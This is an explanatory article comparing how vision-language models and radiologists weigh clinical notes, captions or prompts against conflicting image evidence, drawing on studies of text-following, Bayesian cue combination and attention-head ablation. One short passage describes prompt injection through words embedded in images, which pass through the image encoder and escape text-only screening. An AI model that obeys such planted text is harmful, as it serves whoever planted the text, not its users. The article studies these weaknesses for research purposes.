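# When text overrides what the image shows, in AI models and in radiologists

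## How models and radiologists combine words with images

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text and images together and answers in text. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, also use both, because a scan normally comes with a note about the patient. The text and image usually agree. But suppose a chest X-ray shows clear lungs and the referring doctor has written "pneumonia" on the note. This is an image-text conflict, because the note supports a diagnosis that the X-ray is evidence against. A model or radiologist who answers yes when asked whether the patient has pneumonia is text-following. The term describes only the behaviour, not the reason for it or whether it was a mistake.

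Vision-language models often follow the text when it conflicts with the image, and radiologists report different things from the same scan when the accompanying history changes. The resemblance is loose because models and radiologists take in text in very different ways.

### From pixels to tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model does most of the reasoning and writes the answer, and a link between them lets the language model use the encoder's vectors. The whole model takes an image and a text as input, so its answer can depend on either or both.

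MedGemma 1.5, for example, has the same architecture as Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model, with an image encoder trained for medicine (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors that each represent a square of the X-ray about 56 pixels across. A last step converts these to the length that the language model uses for its own vectors.

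The language model splits the note and the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The 256 image vectors also serve as tokens. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports, explains that the software can join the image and text tokens into one sequence because they have the same dimensions, and that the language model then writes its answer token by token, basing each one on the image, the text and what it has already written.

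A CT scan, which images the body as a stack of slices, takes up far more of that sequence. The MedGemma developers capped it at 85 slices, or 21,760 image tokens, partly to leave room for text. The prompts for training on CT and MRI scans also included the "indication", the part of a report that gives the reason for the scan. MedGemma therefore learned to write findings from images and clinical text together.

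Inside the language model, attention moves information between positions in the sequence. For each token, an attention head scores the tokens available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds their contents to that token in those proportions. Each layer has several heads, and the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers. The word "pneumonia" in the note and a patch of lung in the image can therefore both feed into the position where the model is about to write yes or no. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that this mixing can happen at any layer.

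Training determines how much the image and the note each contribute to a model's output, and nothing in the model's design gives the image priority. One word can outweigh 256 image tokens because influence depends on the attention weights and the content of the tokens, and very little on their number.

### What a radiologist receives

The radiologist's text comes from the referrer, a clinician who examines the patient and fills in a request. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, write that the request may contain the current problem, past and co-existing illness, medications, allergies, whether the patient has fasted, the suspected diagnosis, and the question that the scan should answer. The request may go first to the radiographer, who takes the images and passes them on to the radiologist with the request. Or it may go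 straight to the radiologist, who uses it to choose how to perform the scan, so the text affects the images themselves.

Professional bodies treat using this information as part of the radiologist's job, and Castillo and colleagues' review concludes that it improves accuracy. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for referrers to provide pertinent signs and symptoms and recommends that they include a specific question. It also calls for the radiologist's report to answer that question and compare earlier examinations where they exist. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) recommend that the radiologist also have access to medical records and laboratory results. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* require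 British referrers to supply sufficient medical data, but the stated purpose is to let a practitioner decide whether the radiation exposure is worthwhile, not to help interpret the image.

Real requests often contain much less information than this. *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* (Parillo, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2024) graded 762 requests at one Italian hospital by whether they contained a working diagnosis, clinical information and a diagnostic question. In one example of a top-grade request, the doctor orders an urgent abdominal CT on the 26th day after bowel surgery, describes worsening pain, and asks the radiologist to measure free air and fluid and to rule out a loss of blood supply to the bowel. In a lowest-grade example, the entire request is "chest X-ray". Only 8 of the 762 requests earned the top grade, and 468 contained at most one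 of the three elements. Requests for routine checks scored worst, perhaps because their purpose seemed obvious to the doctors who ordered them.

The clinical history a radiologist receives may be complete, partial or wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that radiologists may misinterpret images when referral details are inadequate, missing or misleading, and recommends copying the referrer's text into the report in case someone later has to review it.

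### Three routes for misleading text

The simplest way text can mislead is by saying something false about the image it accompanies. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) pair a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (a modality is a kind of input, here text or image). An imaging request that mistakenly says "pneumonia" can mislead a radiologist in the same way. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) covers misleading messages that use various persuasive strategies and can continue over several rounds of conversation.

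A question can also contain a false premise. "Which lobe of the lung contains the pneumonia?" implies that the patient has pneumonia, and naming any lobe accepts that premise. If the X-ray is clear, the right response is to reject the question. This is harder than choosing between yes and no, because no lobe is a correct answer and a reader focused on answering may never check the premise.

A picture can also contain words, called image-embedded text, which the model reads from the pixels. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending VLMs against misleading embedded text, traces the problem to a 2021 report by Goh and colleagues. They reported that CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, could classify a photograph by a misleading label in it instead of by the object shown. Embedded words can act as false evidence about what the picture shows, or as an instruction that replaces the user's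 task. Planting them to change what a model does or concludes is called prompt injection, as is planting text in a document or web page for the same purpose.

Captions and questions enter a VLM as text tokens, but words embedded in an image pass through the image encoder and become visual tokens, so software that screens only the written prompt will not detect them. A model that follows a label in the pixels is using the image, so "preferring text to images" is a slightly awkward description of the error. A reader of medical scans cannot ignore all the writing in them, because X-rays routinely carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and a radiologist needs it.

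### Measuring accuracy and influence

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or test identifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases identified as healthy. In *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients*, chest X-ray identified 4 of the 8 patients whose diagnosis at 28 days was pneumonia, a sensitivity of 50 percent. It ruled out pneumonia in 97 of the 103 patients without it, a specificity of 94 percent.

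With only eight cases, one more detection would have raised the sensitivity by more than 12 points. But *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients that found similar figures. Against CT, chest X-ray had a sensitivity of 44 percent and a specificity of 93 percent for opacities, the whiter areas of lung that pneumonia and several other conditions produce. Judging a reader requires both measures, because someone who called every film abnormal would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

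Neither measure explains why a reader sided with the note. Explaining that requires separating evidence strength from modality weight. Evidence strength is how far one input, taken alone, moves a reader or model towards an answer. In an example from Barua and colleagues, a passage describes the sky as overcast and gray, but the photograph beside it shows a clear blue sky. The passage alone might make "gray" almost certain, while a badly blurred copy of the photograph would barely favour "blue". Modality weight is how much a model counts evidence from text or image when it combines the two, regardless of how strong that evidence is. A model that gives text more weight would choose "gray" even if the passage and the photograph were equally convincing on their own.

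Barua and colleagues have a formula that separates how strong each input's evidence is from how much weight the model gives it. A passage usually states its answer outright, while an image needs interpretation, so text can win under equal weights because it is the stronger evidence. The chest X-ray is a rather extreme case. The note gives the answer in one word, but the reader has to check the whole of both lungs to establish from the image that there is no pneumonia. If a model follows the note because its encoder gets little out of X-rays, a better encoder might help. If it extracts the evidence well enough and then discounts it, the fault lies in how it combines its inputs, and a better encoder would help less.

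### When the text deserves to win

A clear X-ray is weaker evidence than it looks. Take 100 patients whose symptoms are so typical that 80 of them really do have pneumonia (an invented figure, for illustration). If X-ray detects half of the pneumonias and clears 94 percent of the other patients, then 40 of the 80 will have a clear film, and so will about 19 of the remaining 20. Of these 59 patients with clear films, 40 have pneumonia, or 68 percent. In odds, the calculation is

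4 × (1 − 0.50) / 0.94 ≈ 2.1,

where 4 is the odds of pneumonia before the X-ray (80 to 20) and 2.1 is the odds after a clear one. The film has lowered the probability from 80 percent to 68, and "yes" is still the better answer.

The patients behind the 50 percent figure, by contrast, had no respiratory symptoms or signs, although their doctors suspected a lung infection. Few of them had pneumonia, and among the 101 with a clear X-ray, only 4 did. The illustration assumes that X-ray would perform equally well in both groups. That may not be exactly true, but the gap between 4 percent and 68 percent is far too wide for a difference in performance to explain. Most of the gap comes from what the doctor knew before the X-ray, which the radiologist learns from the note.

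The misses also have physical causes. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that an X-ray can look normal early in the illness, especially in patients who are dehydrated or have weak immune systems. The problem extends beyond pneumonia. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, which covers seven kinds of abnormality, 1,592 of the 3,573 findings that CT confirmed were not visible on the matching chest X-ray, so closer study of the X-ray would not have revealed them.

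The note alone is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. The American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), requires both clinical signs and symptoms and confirmation by chest imaging for a standard diagnosis, because symptoms cannot distinguish pneumonia from other infections of the lower airways. The note's value also depends on whether it records an observation or a suspicion. "Fever and cough for three days" reports something that a clinician or patient observed, but "pneumonia" may be only the suspicion that the doctor ordered the X-ray to test, in which case a reader who counts it as an independent finding mistakes the suspicion for evidence.

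The correct answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "Does this patient have pneumonia?", the reader can use everything available, and the history may rightly decide the answer. "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" is only about the film, so a reader who describes an opacity in clear lungs has made an error, even if a CT scan the next day finds pneumonia. Some experiments in which text and image conflict have no correct answer of either kind. Barua and colleagues, for example, treat neither "gray" nor "blue" as correct because they want to measure which source prevails, and a high rate of text-following in a design like theirs is not evidence of inaccuracy. To count an answer as an error caused by the text, an experimenter needs to know the truth of the case and what the same reader would have answered from the image alone.

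## Photographs and documents paired with contradictory text

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten vision-language models on 5,500 questions about images, with a passage of text added to each. The images were everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. Each model got every question three times, once with text that supported the right answer, once with text that supported a wrong answer and once with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the ten models, wrote the supporting and misleading passages for the photographs, documents and figures. In the web-page task, the models had to name the brand behind a site. The text was the page's HTML, and the misleading version contained another brand's name, as a phishing site's code might. A sentence before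 the text warned the models that the text could be wrong.

The researchers recorded each model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone. They then took the cases where those answers differed and looked at which one the model gave when it had both sources. Their text preference ratio is the share of text answers among all the answers that matched either source. For misleading passages about photographs, five of the ten models scored as follows:

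| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a misleading passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |

"Blind faith" describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, fairly well, but it describes Claude Sonnet badly. The ratio also doesn't reflect all of the lost accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29 percent, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, so some of its new wrong answers probably matched neither the image nor the text.

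Whether the text was true made little difference to Claude Haiku's answers. Its ratio was 87 percent for correct passages and 83 percent for misleading ones.

GPT-4o's preference for misleading text also varied with the task. It was 18 percent on document questions, 27 percent on photograph questions and 49 percent on mathematical ones. Its accuracy without a passage fell in the same order, from 85 percent to 78 and then 59. Claude Sonnet had the same pattern, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference for misleading text was 84 percent or more on all three.

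Deng and colleagues looked at this more directly by sorting cases by the model's certainty, meaning the probability it gave its own answer when it had only one source. Models tended to give the image answer when they were certain from the image but not from the text, and the text answer when the reverse was true. When both certainties were low, they often gave an answer that matched neither source. Blind faith in text would not predict that models follow the image when they are more certain from it.

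Telling a model to focus on the image did little. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8 percent when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when it was told to focus on the image. Larger language models helped somewhat. Text preference with misleading passages fell from 86 percent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to 68 percent in the 34-billion-parameter version. Further training helped much more. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some of them with misleading passages, raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on photographs with misleading text from 29 to 71 percent. Its score fell by two points on photographs without a passage and by five on those with a correct one, so the training also reduced how much it benefited from correct text.

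Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because the language model inside a VLM learns from far more pure text than image-text pairs. They derive upper limits on a model's expected error. With N text-only examples and M image-text examples, the limit for image-text problems contains a term multiplied by N/(N + M), and the limit for text problems contains the same term multiplied by M/(N + M). If there are 99 text examples for every image-text pair, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.01. But an upper limit can be high when the actual error is low, and a model that is worse at image-text problems in general won't necessarily follow the text when it conflicts with the image. The fine-tuning result shows that training matters, but it does not test this explanation.

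### Models that follow the image

Hua and colleagues paired photographs with false captions and found that some models favored the image over the text. They told each model which source to report, so every question had a correct answer. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the picture, mostly because they named what the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on three of the five datasets but did poorly at reporting the image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels square. The researchers could recover both labels from the models' internal states, so the models had not simply failed to take in one source.

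*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten "omni-modal" models, which accept sound as well as text and images. Each of the 1,000 tests combined a picture, a sound and a sentence, all unrelated to one another. The model had to choose which of three labels, one for each input, described what the example was "mainly about". Eight of the ten models chose the picture's label more than half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72 percent of tests and the sentence's label in only 7 percent. When the test contained just a picture and a sentence, all ten models favoured the picture.

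The sentences were slightly longer labels, such as "the bird is squawking". When a photograph of a truck is paired with only one short sentence, the example is arguably mainly about the truck, so the question may have favoured the image. The passages in *Words or Vision*, by contrast, answered a specific question about the picture, and the models tested on them were mostly from 2024. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Counting how often a model follows each source cannot show which one does, because the count depends on both the strength of the evidence in each source and the weight the model gives to text or images in general.

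### Sight and touch

Psychologists faced a similar puzzle with the human senses. Barua and colleagues recount that early researchers described one sense as dominating another, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. Later researchers degraded what people saw and found that the dominant sense could change.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, had people judge the size of an object by sight and touch together. They made sight less reliable by adding visual noise, and people's judgements then depended less on sight and more on touch. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the mathematical rule that people come close to following. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two senses, and the weight of sight is

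(1/σV²) / (1/σV² + 1/σH²),

where σV² and σH² are the variances of the visual and touch estimates, or how widely each scatters around the true size. Suppose the variance is 1 for sight and 4 for touch. Sight then gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. Noise that raises the variance of sight to 16 reverses the two weights. Neither sense is dominant by nature, and influence passes gradually from one to the other as their reliability changes.

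### Degrading each source separately

Barua and colleagues took the same approach to four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Of their 2,765 conflicts, 2,000 use photographs, documents and misleading passages from *Words or Vision*, so the study partly re-examines the material behind the "blind faith" claim. In one, the number on a scanned invoice is 100001, but the passage gives it as 52479. The other 765 use real-world scenes, such as a green traffic light paired with text that says all the lights are red.

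The researchers applied six levels of blur to each image and replaced between none and all of the words in each passage with random ones, giving 36 versions of every conflict. Preferences shifted smoothly towards the text as the image became blurrier, and towards the image as more words were replaced. The speed of the shift depended on the material. On documents, the mildest blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image answer to the text answer, probably because it made small print illegible.

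A smooth shift could come from a model that blends its two sources or, when averaged over many cases, from one that always follows the more certain source. To tell these apart, the researchers derived a formula for what a blending model should do.

### Deriving the rule

Call the answer that the text supports aT and the answer that the image supports aV. The model's preference when it has both sources, s, is the natural logarithm of the odds of aT against aV:

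s = log [ P(aT | text, image) / P(aV | text, image) ]

A positive s favours the text answer, a negative s favours the image answer, and zero is a tie. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In the earlier pneumonia example, we multiplied the odds from the symptoms (4) by the effect of the clear film (0.50/0.94). Adding their logarithms instead gives 1.39 − 0.63 = 0.76.

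Bayes' rule divides s in the same way, into new evidence and what the model favoured beforehand:

s = log [ P(text, image | aT) / P(text, image | aV) ] + π0

Here π0 is the prior, the model's preference between the two answers given only the question. The other term compares the probability of this text and image if aT were true with their probability if aV were true.

The next step needs an assumption, which research on the human senses also makes: once the answer is fixed, the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence. The probabilities of independent things multiply, so their logarithms add, and the evidence splits into a part from the text, eT, and a part from the image, eV:

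s = eT + eV + π0

Because the two sources support opposite answers, eT is normally positive and eV normally negative. Neither can be observed directly, but if the model has only the passage and the question, its preference should be eT + π0, so subtracting π0 gives eT. Using only the image and the question gives eV in the same way. The researchers therefore measured each model's preference four times per case: from the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both.

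So far, each source counts for exactly as much in combination as it does alone. The last step lets the model count one for more or less than that, by giving each source a weight:

s = βT·eT + βV·eV + π0

The evidence strengths eT and eV vary from case to case, while the modality weights βT and βV stay the same for a given model and dataset. "Weight" means something different here than in the work on sight and touch, where noise lowers the weight of a sense. In this formula, noise lowers the evidence strength, and the weights represent whatever bias remains.

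Suppose that βT = 0.6, βV = 1, π0 = 0 and eV = −2. If eT = 3, then s = 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the model follows the image with a probability of about 55 percent. If eT = 4, then s = 2.4 − 2 = +0.4, and it follows the text with a probability of about 60 percent. In both cases the model gives text only six-tenths of the weight it gives images, so someone who saw only its answer in the second case would be wrong to record a preference for text.

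### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights to cases in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict s for new cases in which both were degraded. R², the share of the variation in s that the predictions account for, averaged 0.69 over the three datasets for Gemma3-4B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

Simpler rules fit worse: R² was 0.22 to 0.35 lower for a rule that follows whichever source is more certain, which is good evidence that the models blend their sources, and 0.14 to 0.32 lower for a rule without the weights. More complicated rules barely improved the fit. One that let the strength of the image change the effect of the text raised R² by at most 0.001. The independence assumption predicts this, though it is a little surprising because attention can mix the two sources at every layer. The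 prior fit less well for one model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the researchers let the prior's coefficient vary, it was between 0.53 and 0.66, so the preference the model had from the question alone counted for less than Bayes' rule implies.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the weights would still work with other kinds of damage. They blacked out pixels instead of blurring images, and had a language model rewrite passages to give less and less support instead of scrambling them. One original passage describes a skier whose skis clearly show the brand name "Rossignol", while the photograph shows Fischer skis. In later versions the lettering is faint, then partial, and the last version mentions no brand. The weights from the blur and word-noise tests predicted these new cases almost as well as newly fitted weights, with R² at most 0.021 lower, so they are unlikely to be a by-product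 of one way of degrading the input.

### Why the text was stronger

The fitted weights make it possible to estimate how much each cause contributed to the text-following. The ranges below cover the three datasets, and the comparison of evidence uses undamaged text and images. A weight ratio below one means that the model gives images more weight than text.

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
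|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

Text was stronger evidence than images for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. Two of the four models still gave images considerably more weight than text. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text more weight on all three datasets, and the difference was slight on documents.

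The results for Qwen3.5-4B show how the two causes interact. On documents, the model's average evidence was 4.36 for the text answer and 3.03 for the image answer. After weighting, these were nearly equal, at 2.36 and 2.48. On real-world scenes, the evidence was 4.77 for the text answer and 1.65 for the image answer, or 2.27 and 1.17 after weighting, so the model usually gave the text answer. It weighted images about one and a half times as heavily as text in both cases, so the results differed mainly because it got less evidence from images of scenes than from images of documents.

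The text had this advantage because each passage was meant to supply a particular answer, while the image still had to be interpreted. The models favoured the intended answer in 92 to 96 percent of cases when given only the passage, and in 69 to 91 percent when given only the image. The image results were lower partly because the models misread some pictures and partly because some pictures were ambiguous. The factor of 1.4 to 3.8 is therefore specific to these models and this material, and would change with vaguer passages or clearer pictures.

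Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" largely results from stronger textual evidence, and that one rule can cover both text-following and image-following models. The first conclusion is well supported for the models they tested, but they tested none of the ten models in *Words or Vision*. The second is more speculative. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a model given only the sentence "the bird is squawking" should be close to certain of the label "bird squawking", so weak text seems unlikely to explain why the models followed the image so often. Those models may give images more weight, or the question about what the example is "mainly about" may have changed how they used the sentence. Measuring their answers from the text alone and the image alone would help to decide between these explanations.

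### Limits of the rule

The four models are small, but Barua and colleagues repeated the work on larger versions of three of them, up to 12 billion parameters. The rule fitted about as well, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87. Two of the three gave text less weight relative to the image than their smaller versions did. Gemma3's ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 0.96–1.27 to 0.80–0.90. This might partly explain why text-following declined with size in the LLaVA-NeXT family, though nobody measured text and image weights there. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

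The preferences are also forced choices. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two answers they supplied, averaged over the tokens in each, instead of letting it write its own. This can go wrong for trivial reasons. Gemma3 might be about to write "No" and assign almost no probability to "no", so the researchers had to start its answers with "The answer is" to get sensible figures. As a check, they let the models reason freely and then choose between the two answers by letter. They discarded the 20 to 25 percent of cases in which swapping the letters changed the choice. In the rest, the choice agreed with the sign of s 75 to 82 percent of the time, and more often when s was large. The measure is a reasonable guide to what a model will answer, but it is often wrong in close cases.

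The theory also does not explain the weights, which come from fitting. It gives no reason why GLM-4.6V-Flash favours images or why Qwen2.5-VL-3B favours text. Once someone has measured a model, the theory can predict how that model will behave in new conditions, but it cannot predict the weights of an unmeasured model.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested the prior, the part of the rule that the other experiments had varied least. Each picture in their main set breaks an expectation. For example, one shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. The image conflicts with what the model would answer without it, rather than with an accompanying passage. In ten of eleven open models, blurring the image and a stronger expectation each made the model less likely to give the answer the image shows, and the two effects added up, as the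 rule predicts. But together they accounted for only 3 to 10 percent of the variation in which answer the models gave.

This result looks poor beside an R² of 0.80, probably largely because the two teams measured the image differently. Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur, which doesn't distinguish a large, obvious eagle from a small, half-hidden one. Barua and colleagues measured the evidence that each model got from each picture. If that difference explains the gap, the outcome in a particular case depends mostly on how well the model can read the picture, and blur alone is a poor predictor. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In all three, a clearer image was more likely to prevail over the text, so this part of the account holds for recent commercial models.

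### Arithmetic problems and charts

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that a model's response to a damaged source can reverse from one task to another. In their arithmetic test, a model received one word problem as ordinary text and a different one as a picture of text, and had to give a single answer. In their chart test, it received a chart and a written report that supported different answers to the same question. The prompts called the two inputs Source A and Source B and alternated the labels so that neither seemed like the main one. The researchers then made either the image or the text harder to read, in steps, and measured how far the model moved towards the other source.

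In arithmetic, damaging the text shifted the preferences of five of the six open models more than damaging the image did. On the 229 chart conflicts, damaging the chart shifted all six models' preferences more than damaging the report did. Idefics3-8B had the largest swing. In one of the two arithmetic sets, its preference typically moved by 4.8 when the text was damaged and by 0.75 when the image was, on a log-probability scale like that of s. With charts, it moved by 7.4 when the chart was damaged and by 4.5 when the report was.

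The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table containing the same numbers, so the charts' graphics were not responsible for it. It also persisted after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered a model's accuracy when the model had only that source.

The weights could still be stable despite this result. The movement in s when the text is damaged should equal βT times the evidence lost from the text, so a bigger movement can mean a bigger weight or a bigger loss. Accuracy measures that loss only roughly, since a model can become much less certain and still give the right answer. The two tasks also differ in several ways. In the arithmetic task, the sources pose separate problems that the model has to solve, whereas in the other task the report contains the needed figure and the model has to read the chart. Ghosh and colleagues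 acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause. Their result does show that one task is not enough to call these models generally "text-preferring" or "image-preferring".

They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, using only the models' written answers. Like the open models, both shifted more when the chart was damaged than when the report was. Some of this imbalance was inevitable, because both models already preferred the chart when everything was clean, so damaging the report could hardly push them further towards it. Even with the chart lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5 percent of the answers that matched one source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4 percent. The arithmetic result for GPT-5.6-Luna is more informative because the model started closer to the middle, following the text in about 60 to 66 percent of its answers. Damaging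 the image moved it 32 points towards the text, and damaging the text moved it 61 points towards the image.

### What current models still misread

If text often wins because models get too little out of images, it matters how well the newest models interpret images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31 percent of the errors, and miscounting objects caused 23 percent. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed nearly the same share to perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

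In the first version of the exam, people did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and algorithms, while the models did the opposite. More reasoning did not help the models much with vision. Kelly and colleagues grouped each question with three close variants and counted a group as solved only if the model answered every question in it correctly on all four tries. By this measure, switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut its score by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 points on vision.

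The 73 percent should be interpreted carefully because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. It describes the remaining errors, which are becoming rare. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, reliably solved 90 percent of the vision groups and 98 percent of those in mathematics and algorithms. According to the cue-combination account, better vision should make a model harder to mislead with text even if its weights stay the same. The exam cannot confirm this because it does not pair its pictures with misleading passages. Some of its questions are themselves misleading, however, and in 8 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question.

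## A wrong object count in the question, traced inside the model

A vision-language model may correctly count three waterlilies in a photograph, then describe four when asked to describe "the four waterlilies". *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) examines this error in three open models of about seven billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The photographs came from CountBench, a set of 491 images with known object counts. The researchers first asked the model how many objects each image showed and dropped the image if the answer was wrong. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the image showed. If it described the false number without correcting it, they recorded a "prompt-induced hallucination", which is text-following in response to a false premise.

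With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true count. They followed the false number in the question in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, that rate approached 80 to 90 percent, and the size of the error made little difference. Some responses described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision followed such extreme numbers less often than the other two models, but still often.

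The models were also less certain of larger counts. On the plain question, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects, but beyond that they spread more probability over neighbouring numbers. The cue-combination formula predicts more text-following when the evidence from the image is weak. Across individual images, though, the correlation between these probabilities and text-following was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision, so uncertainty is at best part of the explanation. Dropping the images that a model miscounted did not remove every case where the image evidence was weak. LLaVA-OneVision counted seven objects correctly only 48 percent of the time, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

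Rudman and colleagues point out that the models invented details for objects that were not there. Shown two pairs of leggings and asked about three, Qwen2-VL described the third pair as white, without a pattern. One could object that a model told to "describe the four waterlilies" is only following instructions when it describes four. Rudman and colleagues reply that the prompt specifies objects "in the image", and the description of a third pair of leggings is clearly false, whatever the reason for it.

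### Switching off attention heads

To find out how the false number reached the answer, Rudman and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time. A head normally produces a different output at each token. The researchers replaced these outputs with their average, which removes anything specific to one token, such as the number four. They then repeated the misleading prompts and recorded how often the answer changed from the false number to the true one.

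A few heads had large effects. Switching off head 3 in the first layer corrected 49 percent of LLaVA-OneVision's hallucinations and 39 percent of Qwen2-VL's. In Janus-Pro the most influential head was number 20, also in the first layer, which corrected 31 percent. The researchers then switched off the most influential heads together, ten in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three in Qwen2-VL:

| Model | Followed the false count | Gave the true count despite the false one | Correct on the plain question |
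|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% → 1% | 46% → 78% | 77% → 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 3% | 38% → 71% | 78% → 79% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% → 10% | 31% → 71% | 80% → 79% |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced text-following by only two to six points. With the chosen heads off, Qwen2-VL described two pairs of leggings and no longer included an invented third pair.

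The researchers chose the heads for their effect on counting, but the heads also affected responses about colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, as in "the purple banana" for a yellow one, switching the heads off reduced text-following from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro. The heads seem to carry the prompt's wording as well as its content. The counting prompts wrote their numbers as digits, and Janus-Pro used a digit in 44 percent of its responses, nearly all of them wrong. Switching the heads off reduced this to 3 percent, and the model mostly spelled the numbers out instead. But Qwen2-VL copied the phrasing of the colour prompts more often with the heads off, even as it corrected the colour, so the heads may not have the same function in every model.

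Switching off the heads did little harm to the models' performance on other tasks. In one test, the model had to repeat a sentence if the image contained a certain object. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 100 to 96 percent, and the other two models' scores did not change. On MM-Vet, which covers a range of visual skills, the largest loss was 1.7 points, and on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, no model lost accuracy. None of these tests pairs a poor image with correct and useful text, where copying the prompt should help. But switching off ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three cut the share of corrected hallucinations from 67 to 3 percent, apparently because it disrupted the model's writing in general.

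LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but are built on the same language model, Qwen2. They share their two most influential heads and five of their top ten. This is decent evidence that the copying comes from the language model and predates its training on images, although Rudman and colleagues did not test Qwen2 on its own.

### Did the model read the image?

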